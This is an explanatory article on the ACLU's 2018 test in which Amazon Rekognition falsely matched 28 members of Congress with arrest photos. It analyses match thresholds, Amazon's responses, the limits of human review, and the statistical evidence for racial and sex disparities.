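# The ACLU's 2018 test of Amazon Rekognition on members of Congress

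## How the test was run and what it found

On July 26, 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published a test in which Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for analyzing images, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photos of other people. Amazon launched Rekognition in November 2016 and sells it through its computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers send photos or video to Amazon's servers and receive an analysis, without having to train their own software. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the service can label objects, read text in a picture, flag nudity, recognize celebrities and search for a face in a collection of faces.

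Few people outside the company knew that police were using that last feature until May 2018, when the ACLU's California branches released emails between Amazon employees and local officials, obtained through freedom of information requests during a six-month investigation. The ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* describes two customers. Amazon said that Orlando, Florida, was searching for people in footage from the city's surveillance cameras. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had built a mobile app that let deputies compare any image with a database of 300,000 faces. The ACLU and a coalition of other groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, demanding that he stop selling the tool to governments. The Congressional Black Caucus also wrote to him before the test, warning of "profound negative unintended consequences"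 for Black people, undocumented immigrants and protesters. *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018), in the New York Times, reported that the caucus urged Bezos to hire more lawyers, engineers and data scientists of color to help correct for racial bias.

### How a face search works

The ACLU's test used a one-to-many search, in which software compares a single photo (the probe) with every face in a collection (the gallery). Police need this kind of search to identify an unknown person from a photo. The ACLU's probes were photos of members of Congress, and its gallery was a set of 25,000 arrest photos.

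AWS describes the steps in a service card, a document on the intended uses and limits of its face matching. The customer first builds a gallery, since Amazon doesn't supply one. The software finds the face in each photo, crops it, turns it upright and converts it into a "face vector", a list of numbers that represents the face. The gallery stores only these vectors. When the customer submits a probe photo, the software also converts that face into a vector, compares it with those in the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. Amazon designed the score to be high for photos of the same person and low for photos of different people, whatever the lighting, pose or expression. The service discards every pair that scores below a cutoff, called the match threshold, and returns the rest from highest score to lowest.

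Customers can set the threshold to any value from 0 to 100. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the reference page for programmers searching a gallery with a photo, calls this optional setting FaceMatchThreshold and lists a default of 80. The default was also 80 in July 2018, when an Amazon spokeswoman confirmed to Singer that the ACLU had used the default.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false match is a reported match between photos of two different people, and a missed match is a failure to report a match when the person is in the gallery. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

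A score of 80 does not mean an 80 percent chance that the match is correct, but Amazon's wording makes it easy to think so. Its reference page defines the threshold as a minimum "confidence" and puts a percent sign after the 80, while the search results label the same number "similarity". AWS's *What is facial recognition?* treats the two words as synonyms. For objects in a photo, Amazon defines a confidence score as the probability that the label is right. BuzzFeed News, covering the test, explained the threshold as a percentage likelihood.

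The score for a pair of faces depends only on the two images, but the chance that a reported match is correct also depends on whether the person is in the gallery and how many other people in it might look similar. If the person is absent, every match is wrong, however high it scores. All 28 matches in the ACLU's test scored at least 80. If a score of 80 meant an 80 percent chance of being correct, about 22 of them should have been correct, but the ACLU reported that none were. POGO describes the threshold as a scale specific to each system, so 80 on Rekognition and 80 on a rival's software may not mean the same thing.

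### The method

Jacob Snow, a technology and civil liberties attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, described the test in a short report, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018). According to Snow, the group used Rekognition to build a face database and search tool from 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. It then searched that database with public photos of every current member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default match settings. The privacy blogger Dissent (2018), in *Amazon’s Rekognition messes up, matches 28 lawmakers to mugshots*, reproduces part of an Ars Technica story, which adds that the group used the official photos of all 535 members and that Snow said it had downloaded the mugshots from a "public source".

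The test cost $12.33. The ACLU had no special access and used the system that Amazon offered to the public, so a small police department could have set up the same search for about the same price.

The ACLU of Northern California said in its press release that it had verified the results with an independent expert. BuzzFeed News identified the expert as Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist who was then a postdoctoral scholar at UC Berkeley's School of Information. Kroll told the outlet that the results fitted a broader pattern in machine learning research, where accurate recognition across large sets of people remained difficult, and that Rekognition as it stood should not be used for some police applications. Neither the press release nor the BuzzFeed story specifies what the verification involved. Kroll may have rerun the searches, inspected the output, or only reviewed the procedure, and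 these checks would differ considerably in strength.

### The result

Rekognition returned false matches for 28 of the 535 members, or 5.2 percent. Three were senators and 25 were representatives. Snow published all the names, which divide by party into 15 Democrats and 13 Republicans, from 18 states:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Edward Markey (Massachusetts) | John Isakson (Georgia), Pat Roberts (Kansas) |
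| House | Sanford Bishop (Georgia), George Butterfield (North Carolina), Lacy Clay (Missouri), Mark DeSaulnier (California), Adriano Espaillat (New York), Ruben Gallego (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (California), Raúl Grijalva (Arizona), Luis Gutiérrez (Illinois), John Lewis (Georgia), David Loebsack (Iowa), Bobby Rush (Illinois), Norma Torres (California), Marc Veasey (Texas) | Thomas Garrett (Virginia), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Steve Knight (California), Leonard Lance (New Jersey), Frank LoBiondo (New Jersey), David McKinley (West Virginia), John Moolenaar (Michigan), Tom Reed (New York), Brad Wenstrup (Ohio), Steve Womack (Arkansas), Lee Zeldin (New York) |

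The ACLU reported that people of color made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress, and that six of the 28 members falsely matched belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including Lewis, a leader of the 1960s civil rights movement.

The 5.2 percent is a share of searches, and each search involved 25,000 comparisons. In all, the test compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces (535 × 25,000). If each of the 28 members had one false match, the software made about two false matches per million comparisons, but about one search in nineteen paired an innocent person with an arrest photo. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of faces in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which grows quickly with *N*. At the ACLU's rate, a gallery of 300,000 faces, the size of Washington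 County's, would produce a false match in nearly half of all searches for people not in it.

That last figure is only a rough extrapolation. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but some faces resemble many others, and the county's photos may have differed from the ACLU's in quality and in the mix of people they showed. The direction of the effect is clear, though. AWS warns customers that a collection with more people carries a higher risk that two of them will look alike.

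### Limits of the design

The ACLU released its settings, the size of its gallery and the names of the 28 members who were falsely matched, but not the arrest photos or the similarity scores. Amazon complained at the time that the group had not published its methodology, and the complaint has some force here, because nobody else can repeat the searches exactly without the photos. The scores matter most for judging Amazon's objection that police should use a higher threshold than the default of 80. Without them, nobody can tell whether the false matches clustered just above 80 or ran well into the nineties.

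The test also measured only false matches, not missed ones. To count missed matches, a tester has to put the people being searched for into the gallery, for instance by adding a second photo of each legislator, and see how often the search fails to find them. The ACLU's gallery contained only arrest photos of other people, so the software had no correct matches to miss. Singer's "5 percent error rate among legislators" was accurate for false matches but did not measure how often Rekognition would miss a person police were looking for.

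The probes were official portraits, which are posed and well lit. Police may have only a frame from a security camera, and AWS lists lighting, head position, focus and resolution among the things that can alter how a face appears to the software. The ACLU's figure can't be assumed to hold for such images, and it is hard to predict whether the rate of false matches would be higher or lower.

A match with an arrest photo is necessarily false if police have never arrested the legislator, but they had arrested Lewis. In May 1961 he was a Freedom Rider, one of the activists who rode interstate buses through the South to challenge segregation at the terminals, and police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested him for using a restroom reserved for white people. He posted his mug shot online in 2014. If Rekognition had matched his congressional portrait with that photo, the match would have been correct.

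The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's story on the test recounted Lewis's 1961 arrest and reported that, according to the ACLU, the software had matched a present-day photo of him with someone else's mug shot. Neither Snow's report nor the press release explains how the ACLU established this, for Lewis or for the other 27. It may have compared names, since arrest photos often come with a name attached and this would settle nearly every case. Kroll's verification may also have covered the question. There is no reason to think that the ACLU got any of the 28 wrong, and Amazon's published objections were to the threshold and the missing methodology. Still, the claim that all the matches were false rests on the ACLU's word and on Kroll's verification, the details of which are unknown.

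### The ACLU's argument

Snow and the ACLU did not offer the test as a piece of measurement for its own sake. They wanted Congress to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt, on police use of face recognition. Drawn together from Snow's report, the press release and the ACLU's later statements, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Rekognition makes false matches as Amazon sells it. The ACLU changed no settings, and 28 members of Congress came back as people with arrest records.
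2. Police use the product in this way. The press release compares the test to the work of the Oregon sheriff's office, which was already searching arrest photos with Rekognition. In a follow-up statement the ACLU (2018) added that Amazon and that office had together written a blog post in June 2017 teaching others to do the same.
3. The errors fall more heavily on people of color. Snow took this from the test and from earlier academic research on face recognition.
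4. A false match can cause serious harm. An officer who reads that a driver has a previous arrest for carrying a concealed weapon will approach the car differently, and a wrong identification could lead to questioning or a search of someone's home. Snow gave a real case involving another technology: police in San Francisco handcuffed an elderly Black woman and made her kneel at gunpoint because an automatic license plate reader had wrongly flagged her car as stolen.
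5. Congress should therefore halt police use of face recognition until it has fully considered the harms.

The ACLU tested one company's product, but the moratorium would have covered every face recognition system that police use, so the test alone could not justify it. Academic research supplied some of the missing evidence about other vendors. Snow also had an argument that did not depend on error rates. He warned in his report that an identification, "whether accurate or not", could lead to people losing their freedom or their lives, and he told BuzzFeed News that a higher threshold would leave the civil rights problem in place and might make it worse. Police could still use the software to find out who had attended a protest, and immigration agents could still use it to monitor immigrants, and it would do both better if it never made a false match.

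## Whether the 80 percent threshold was a fair setting

Amazon replied the day the ACLU published the test. In a statement that Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* printed in full, the company called 80 percent acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals, or other social media use cases" but too low for identifying people. It said it guided police customers to set a threshold of at least 95 percent. It also incorrectly defined the threshold as the "percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match".

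The next day, July 27, Matt Wood, the AWS general manager for deep learning and artificial intelligence, defended the default of 80 percent as good for "a broad set of general use cases". But Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, wrote that Amazon continued to recommend at least 99 percent for police. GeekWire quoted him as saying that Amazon would expect false matches at 80 percent, and that nobody should throw away an oven because the wrong temperature could burn the pizza.

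Amazon therefore accepted that Rekognition makes false matches at the 80 percent threshold, but blamed the ACLU for using that setting. Its comparison with identifying hot dogs was irrelevant, though, because Rekognition labels objects with one function and searches for faces with another, and Amazon itself had chosen 80 percent as the default for faces.

### Amazon's own advice

In a reply the ACLU released on July 26, Snow pointed out that Rekognition had a single default and that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they were using it for. Amazon's website also showed an 80 percent confidence score in an illustration of "Face-Based User Verification". Snow asked why Amazon was displaying that score for faces if it was too low for identifying people.

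The website example is weaker than it looks. Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, so a threshold that produces false matches in a search of 25,000 photos would still rarely accept a random stranger.

The ACLU had better evidence in the June 2017 blog post by Amazon and the Washington County sheriff's office. According to a timeline the ACLU published on July 27, the post set the threshold at 85 percent. A police department that copied the example would have used a threshold much closer to the ACLU's 80 percent than to either of the figures Amazon gave in July 2018.

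Snow also complained that Amazon had gone from 80 to 95 to 99 percent within 48 hours. Counting the 80 is a little unfair, since it was the default setting rather than a recommendation. But Amazon did move from 95 to 99, so a department that set its system to 95 on Thursday's advice would have been below Amazon's minimum by Friday.

The CCTV User Group quotes Wood as writing that Amazon already recommended 99 percent in its documentation. In the current documentation, the AWS reference page for face searches still lists 80 percent as the default, and the sample search code in the developer guide uses 90 percent. The AWS service card gives examples for two kinds of use, and the 99 percent recommendation appears in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*.

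| Where AWS gives the figure | Use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reference page | Any search in which the customer sets no value | 80 |
| Developer guide | Sample code for searching a gallery | 90 |
| Service card | Media, such as finding relatives in vacation videos | 80 (example) |
| Service card | Verifying identity | 95 (example) |
| *The Facts on Facial Recognition* | Personal photo collections | 80 |
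| *The Facts on Facial Recognition* | Uses that need highly accurate matches, with police work as an example | 99 |

Customers can see the recommendation if they find the right page, but searches still use a threshold of 80 percent unless they change it. AWS also warns that even a similarity of 99 percent does not guarantee a correct match. Its service card suggests that customers collect representative pairs of photos, label each pair as the same person or different people, and adjust the threshold until the errors are acceptable, which is more useful than any single number. The advice to police matters less now that AWS has imposed a moratorium on their use of face matching in criminal investigations.

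### Amazon's rerun

Wood backed his argument with a test in which Amazon searched for members of Congress in a gallery of more than 850,000 faces from an academic data set, with the threshold at 99 percent, and got no false matches. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Wood's conclusion that the false matches disappeared even though the gallery was 30 times larger than the ACLU's.

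Amazon changed both the gallery and the threshold, so comparing its rerun with the ACLU's test cannot isolate the effect of the threshold. The larger gallery gave more chances for a false match, which makes the result of zero false matches more impressive. But the new gallery also held different people in different kinds of photos. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Wood himself suggested the ACLU's choice of arrest photos might have skewed its results. If so, replacing them could also have changed the outcome. Searching the same gallery at both 80 and 99 would have shown the effect of the threshold alone, but the published accounts of the rerun give a result only for 99.

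It is possible to estimate what 80 would have done. The ACLU's false match rate of 5.2 percent came from a gallery of 25,000 photos, and Amazon's gallery was 34 times as large. If each block of 25,000 photos gives a probe the same independent 5.2 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.052)^34 ≈ 0.84

At the default threshold, then, about 84 percent of probes would draw a false match, or roughly 450 of the 535 members.

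Like the estimate for Washington County's gallery, this one treats comparisons as independent and assumes that the new photos produce look-alikes at the same rate as the ACLU's. It also assumes that every member is equally likely to be mistaken for someone else, which is almost certainly wrong. A member with ten false matches counts only once, so uneven risk would bring the figure below 84 percent. The different photos could raise or lower it.

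The estimate, though rough, helps both sides. Amazon can argue that raising the threshold probably removed false matches for hundreds of members. The ACLU can argue that its 5.2 percent false match rate understates the problem with the default threshold, since police may search galleries far larger than 25,000. The error rate per search at a given threshold depends on the size of the gallery, so advice to use 80, 95 or 99 percent is incomplete without that size.

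### The cost in missed matches

Amazon's rerun at 99 percent produced no false matches, but a search that returned nothing would have had the same result. To show that 99 percent was a good setting, Amazon also needed to show that Rekognition could still find people who were in the gallery. Neither GeekWire nor the other outlets that covered Wood's post reported a figure for missed matches.

Raising the threshold produces more missed matches because two photos of the same person rarely look identical. Age, lighting, expression and head angle all affect the score, so correct pairs receive a range of scores, and a higher cutoff discards more of them. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client* contains an example from a slide presentation by the Washington County sheriff's office, a correct match with a score of 96.03. Investigators would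 have seen this match at a threshold of 95 but not at 99.

One pair isn't enough to establish how often this happens. The closest thing to a rate comes from iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory that evaluated a later version of Rekognition at a threshold of 95. AWS reports that the software missed about 3 in 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person in the worst-performing of six demographic groups. That rate is very low, but iBeta used sharp, well-lit photos of uncovered faces, and the figure does not apply to a threshold of 99 or to a frame from a store's security camera.

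### A repetition at several thresholds

In 2020 Comparitech, a website that reviews security and privacy products, ran a test that separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of the gallery. Comparitech searched for 530 members of Congress and 1,429 members of the UK Parliament in four sets of 25,000 randomly chosen arrest photos and averaged the results, according to its *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians*.

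In Comparitech's test, Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 American politicians (6.0 percent) and 73 British ones (5.1 percent) at the 80 percent threshold. Comparitech gave the American rate as 13 percent, an arithmetic error that exaggerated the difference between the two countries. Only 12 politicians from the two countries combined had false matches at 90 percent or higher, and none did at 95 percent.

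The ACLU's result therefore holds up with other arrest photos, and so does Amazon's narrower claim that a higher threshold would have removed the false matches. Comparitech's scores suggest that most of the ACLU's 28 false matches scored between 80 and 90 percent. This is an inference from a later test, and Amazon may have changed the software between the two tests.

Comparitech found no false matches at a 95 percent threshold in about 196 million comparisons (1,959 politicians × 100,000 photos). When an error doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, which is roughly 1.5 per 100 million here. At that rate, a search against a gallery of 850,000 would falsely match at most about 1.3 percent of probes, so Amazon's report of no false matches at 99 percent is easy to believe.

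A threshold of 95 is not necessarily safe everywhere, though. In iBeta's evaluation, the worst-performing group had about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons at that threshold, at least 78 times Comparitech's upper limit. At that rate, about 64 percent of probes would falsely match someone in a gallery of 850,000. AWS does not explain how iBeta paired the faces. If iBeta compared people only with others of the same sex and similar skin tone, look-alikes would have been much more common than in a mixed gallery.

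Comparitech did not measure missed matches either, because it wanted to recreate the ACLU's test.

### What Washington County did

Amazon's objection is persuasive only if police use the threshold Amazon recommends. The Washington County sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged by early 2019, did not. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," its spokesperson told Gizmodo.

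According to POGO, the system showed investigators the five most similar faces, however low their scores. By default, Rekognition discards matches that score below 80, so POGO's account implies that someone had lowered the threshold. Whether the office kept the default or lowered it, its threshold was no higher than the ACLU's.

A system that always returns five faces will return five wrong ones whenever the person is not in the gallery. In the ACLU's test, by contrast, about 95 percent of searches correctly returned no match.

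The sheriff's office defended its practice, telling Gizmodo that it treated the results as leads and never as matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Amazon's documentation allowed police to set the threshold below 99 percent when they would benefit from more candidates, as in a search for a missing person. But an anonymous source familiar with the office's system told Gizmodo that investigators used it for crimes from theft to homicide.

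Amazon, which had worked with the office on the design, did not object. It told Gizmodo that using a threshold below 99 percent did not count as irresponsible use, and declined to say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers chose. POGO reports that an AWS spokesman wrote approvingly on Twitter of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* reported that Amazon soon afterward published policy guidelines that again called for a 99 percent threshold, together with human review. These were still recommendations. In July 2018 Gizmodo had asked why Amazon did not refuse to renew contracts with agencies that used lower thresholds.

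The 80 percent threshold was a fair setting for testing the product Amazon shipped, and it was stricter than the practice of Amazon's best-known police customer. But because the ACLU did not test Rekognition at the 99 percent threshold that Amazon recommended to police, its result can't show that a department following that advice would have had the same problem with false matches.

### Whether human review catches the errors

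Washington County's practice depended on a person checking the results, which was Amazon's other defense. On July 26 the company wrote that customers used Rekognition "almost exclusively" to narrow the field for human judgment. Wood cited research by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition software, that found human experts and algorithms working together made the most accurate judgments. Amazon's 2019 guidelines made human review a necessary part of police use.

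Face search software selects for resemblance. When the person being searched for is not in the gallery, the reviewer sees the innocent people who look most like them, and a larger gallery supplies closer look-alikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested how this affects witnesses. The researchers, from the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, recruited 104 Notre Dame students. For each of six men, the students learned his face by sorting eight photos into two piles, took a one-minute break, and then looked at a lineup of six photos, one at a time.

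In most of the lineups, an innocent look-alike replaced the man. This was the person whose face the software (ArcFace, not Rekognition) ranked as most similar to his in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mug shots. The other five photos were fillers, which showed people known to be innocent.

| Gallery size | Chose the look-alike | Chose a filler | Chose nobody (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
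| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

If the students had been equally likely to choose any of the six faces, the look-alike would have received a sixth of the choices. He received about a fifth with the two smaller galleries and about a third with the largest. Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries made the students more confident in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest, and only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant.

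The experiment used only eight suspects, and increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photos made almost no difference. All the photos were of Black men, so 24,000 of them would correspond to a much larger gallery of the general population. The software also returned its top candidate regardless of the score, as Washington County's system did. A high threshold would have withheld some of those look-alikes, perhaps all, so the result is stronger evidence against replacing a threshold with human review than against using both.

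The students stood in for witnesses. Trained examiners might do better, but they still make many mistakes. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by White and colleagues in which professional examiners were right about 70 percent of the time when comparing a face with the eight most similar passport photos from a gallery of more than a million. They also cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, which found that more accurate software made the examiners' job harder because the wrong candidates it returned were more convincing.

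Both an examiner and a witness failed to catch the mistaken face recognition match that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020. The Michigan State Police, using another company's software, searched about 49 million photos for a man seen in a store's surveillance video. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one it had ranked ninth, an outdated driver's license photo of Williams. Police put that photo in a lineup, and a witness picked it. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect they identified through face recognition unless they have other evidence that the person committed the crime.

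## Whether the test shows racial bias

The ACLU also argued that Rekognition's errors fell disproportionately on people of color. Snow reported that people of color made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress. Some coverage mistook the first figure, a share of the false matches, for the error rate among members of color, which was about 10 percent. An NPR story, Connecticut Public's *Facial Recognition Software Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers As Crime Suspects*, said the test misidentified people of color "at a high rate — 39 percent", and Gizmodo Australia gave 39 percent as the error rate for non-white members. Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology* later described the 28 falsely matched members as mostly people of color, but 16 of them were white.

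### Turning the shares into rates

"Nearly 40 percent" of 28 is 11 people, but the ACLU's published list appears to contain 12. Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus: Bishop, Butterfield, Clay, Lewis, Rush and Veasey. The other six are Espaillat, Gallego, Gomez, Grijalva, Gutiérrez and Torres, who all appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Hispanic-American Representatives, Senators, Delegates, and Resident Commissioners by State and Territory* and in a Congressional Hispanic Caucus roster compiled by MacKinney (2017) for National Journal. Snow's report gives no breakdown by name, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but if the ACLU missed someone, it understated its finding.

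The ACLU's 20 percent is also slightly low. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 115th Congress* (2018) lists 51 African American, 46 Hispanic, 18 Asian or Pacific Islander and 2 American Indian members as of July 11, 2018. Four people belong to two of these groups, so the total is 113 people, including non-voting members from Washington, D.C., and the territories. Congress had 535 members at the time, counting non-voting members and leaving out six vacant House seats, so the share was about 21 percent.

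| | ACLU's percentages | Official rosters |
|---|---|---|
| Members of color | 107 of 535 (20%) | 113 of 535 (21%) |
| Members of color with a false match | 11 (10.3%) | 12 (10.6%) |
| Other members with a false match | 17 of 428 (4.0%) | 16 of 422 (3.8%) |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | 1.3% | 0.6% |

On either count, members of color were more than two and a half times as likely as others to have a false match. The rates for Black members (6 of 51) and Hispanic members (6 of 46) were nearly the same. No Asian or American Indian member had a false match, but the expected number at the overall rate of 5.2 percent was only about one.

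### Could it be chance?

Suppose race made no difference, so that the false matches amounted to drawing 28 names from a hat containing all 535. On the ACLU's figures, 107 of the names belong to members of color, and an average draw would include 5.6 of them. The probability of drawing exactly *k* is:

C(107, *k*) × C(428, 28 − *k*) / C(535, 28)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the probabilities for 11 or more gives 1.3 percent. The same calculation for 12 or more, using the roster figures, gives 0.6 percent.

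Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the gap's size is much less certain. With the roster figures, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 1.4 to 5.7, so the true disparity could be modest or very large.

The calculation also assumes that the false matches are independent. If one arrest photo resembled several members, 12 false matches would amount to fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence. A smaller concern is that the ACLU could have compared members by party, age or region and reported whichever split looked worst. But the Congressional Black Caucus and academic researchers had raised the issue of race before the test, so the ACLU already had a reason to examine it.

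### The algorithm or the gallery

If the disparity isn't due to chance, it could have two causes. Rekognition might confuse faces within some racial groups more often than within others. Or the arrest photos might include more people from those groups, giving the software more chances to find a look-alike.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a formula that includes both. For a probe from group *i*, the expected number of false matches is approximately:

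*n*₁*f*ᵢ₁ + *n*₂*f*ᵢ₂ + …

Here *n*₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and *f*ᵢ₁ is the chance that the software falsely matches someone from group *i* with someone from group 1. The vendor's algorithm and threshold determine the *f* terms, and whoever builds the gallery determines the *n* terms. Most false matches occur within a group, so the sum is close to the number of people from the probe's own group multiplied by the false match rate within it. Argueta and colleagues likewise note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women.

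The ACLU's list suggests that the gallery may have influenced the results. Only one of the 28 falsely matched members was a woman, Norma Torres (The Washington Times, 2018). Congress had 112 women, so the false match rate was 0.9 percent for women and 6.4 percent for men. If sex made no difference, a draw of 28 members would include at most one woman about 1 percent of the time, so this gap is about as hard to attribute to luck as the racial one.

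A mostly male gallery would explain the gap between men and women. If Rekognition were equally accurate for both sexes and never confused a man with a woman, the gallery would have to be about 88 percent male to produce that gap. This estimate is sensitive to small changes, since a second woman among the 28 would have lowered it to about 77 percent. Still, an unbalanced gallery can produce a large disparity without any bias in the algorithm.

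The gallery's racial makeup may not fully explain the racial gap. If the software were equally accurate for every group and made false matches only within groups, the false-match rates for Black, Hispanic and white members would imply that only about 13 percent of the people in the gallery were white. Even if the true disparity were near the low end of what the sample allows, the share would be about a quarter. Most American arrest databases probably have a larger white share than that, which suggests that the algorithm contributed to the gap. This evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the software may well confuse Hispanic and white faces with each other.

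The racial gap remains when only men are compared, so the gap between the sexes does not explain it. The Center for American Women and Politics (2017) counted 38 women of color in Congress and four more among the delegates, which leaves about 71 men of color. Eleven of these men had false matches (15 percent), compared with 16 of about 352 white men (5 percent). A gap that large would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. Including women made the racial gap look smaller, because they rarely had false matches and made up more than a third of the members of color but only a sixth of the others.

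To separate the explanations, a researcher would need the race and sex of the people in the gallery and the arrest photo matched to each of the 28 members. The ACLU released none of this. It would be better to repeat the searches with thousands of probe photos and a gallery containing equal numbers of people from each group. If the disparity disappeared, the original gallery caused it, and if it remained, the algorithm was at least partly responsible.

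### Why a gallery effect would still matter

Wood suggested that the arrest photos might have skewed the ACLU's results. Gizmodo Australia replied that police search mugshots too, so any skew in the ACLU's gallery would also affect real searches. The Congressional Black Caucus had already raised this problem in its letter to Bezos. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* quotes the caucus's warning that heavier policing of communities of color produces an "oversampling of data" that could harm them.

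Wood's point is a reasonable defense of the algorithm, but it does little to justify selling it to police. When an officer runs a Black driver's photo through a mugshot database, the driver faces the same risk of a false match whether that risk comes from the software or from the number of Black men in the database.

People in the gallery are also at risk. In the ACLU's scenario, the innocent person is the one whose photo police submit. In a typical investigation, the submitted photo shows an unknown culprit, and the person police wrongly suspect is someone whose photo was already on file, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit. A group that police arrest more often has more people exposed to this risk, even if the algorithm treats every face alike.

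The remedy for a racial disparity depends on its cause. A vendor can reduce an algorithm's disparities, for instance by training it on more varied faces, but that would not change whose photos police keep.

### Gender Shades and Amazon's objection

Snow cited academic research that had found face recognition less accurate for "darker-skinned faces and women", and wrote that the ACLU's results validated the concern. The results fit the finding about skin color but not the one about women, who had far fewer false matches than men.

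The best-known research of this kind was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested whether products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ correctly classified the gender of people in photos. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates above 20 percent. The ACLU tested face matching, which is a different task, and a system could do well at one and badly at the other.

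*Gender Shades* did not test Amazon's software, but a January 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini did. Rekognition misclassified the gender of 31 percent of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Wood responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and facial recognition, which matches faces, use different technology and training data, so an audit of the first could not measure the accuracy of the second. He also said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of gender classification.

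More than 30 AI researchers defended Raji and Buolamwini in an open letter, according to Packt's *Over 30 AI experts join shareholders in calling on Amazon*. Make Tech Easier quotes the researchers as accusing Wood and a colleague, Michael Punke, of having "misrepresented the technical details" of the work and of the state of the art.

Wood was right that the tasks differ, and the 31 percent figure should not be cited as a rate of false matches. But a high error rate in one of a company's face products is a good reason to test the others, since the same gaps in training photos could affect them too. Wood reported that Amazon had searched for photos from parliamentary websites among a million images and found no false matches at a threshold of 99 percent. That is reassuring about the 99 percent threshold, but it left no errors to compare between groups and does not show how the software performs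 at 80 percent, where the ACLU found its disparity.

### What NIST found

In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST measured face matching directly by running one-to-many searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. The algorithms produced more false matches for African American women, according to the announcement reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). But NIST (2019) stressed that not every algorithm had this problem and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

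The agency's current one-to-many test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. It divides them by sex and by four regions of birth: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. In slides updated in December 2025, NIST highlights some very large gaps. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

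These figures still mix the algorithm with the gallery, but NIST publishes the number of people in each group, so it is possible to separate them roughly:

| Women born in | People in gallery | False match rate compared with Eastern European women | After adjusting for number in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 times | about 60 times |
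| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 times | about 50 times |

The gallery made the disparity look larger than it was for East Asian women and much smaller than it was for West African women. The adjustment assumes that all the false matches were within groups and that the software compares the probe with each face separately, which isn't true of some search algorithms. Still, it shows why the ACLU's unadjusted rates could overstate or understate a disparity.

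NIST has found that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally produce more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young. There are exceptions, and some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. *FRTE Demographics*, the page for NIST's continuing evaluation, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in pristine images. The ACLU's use of official portraits therefore doesn't rule out a racial disparity in the algorithm.

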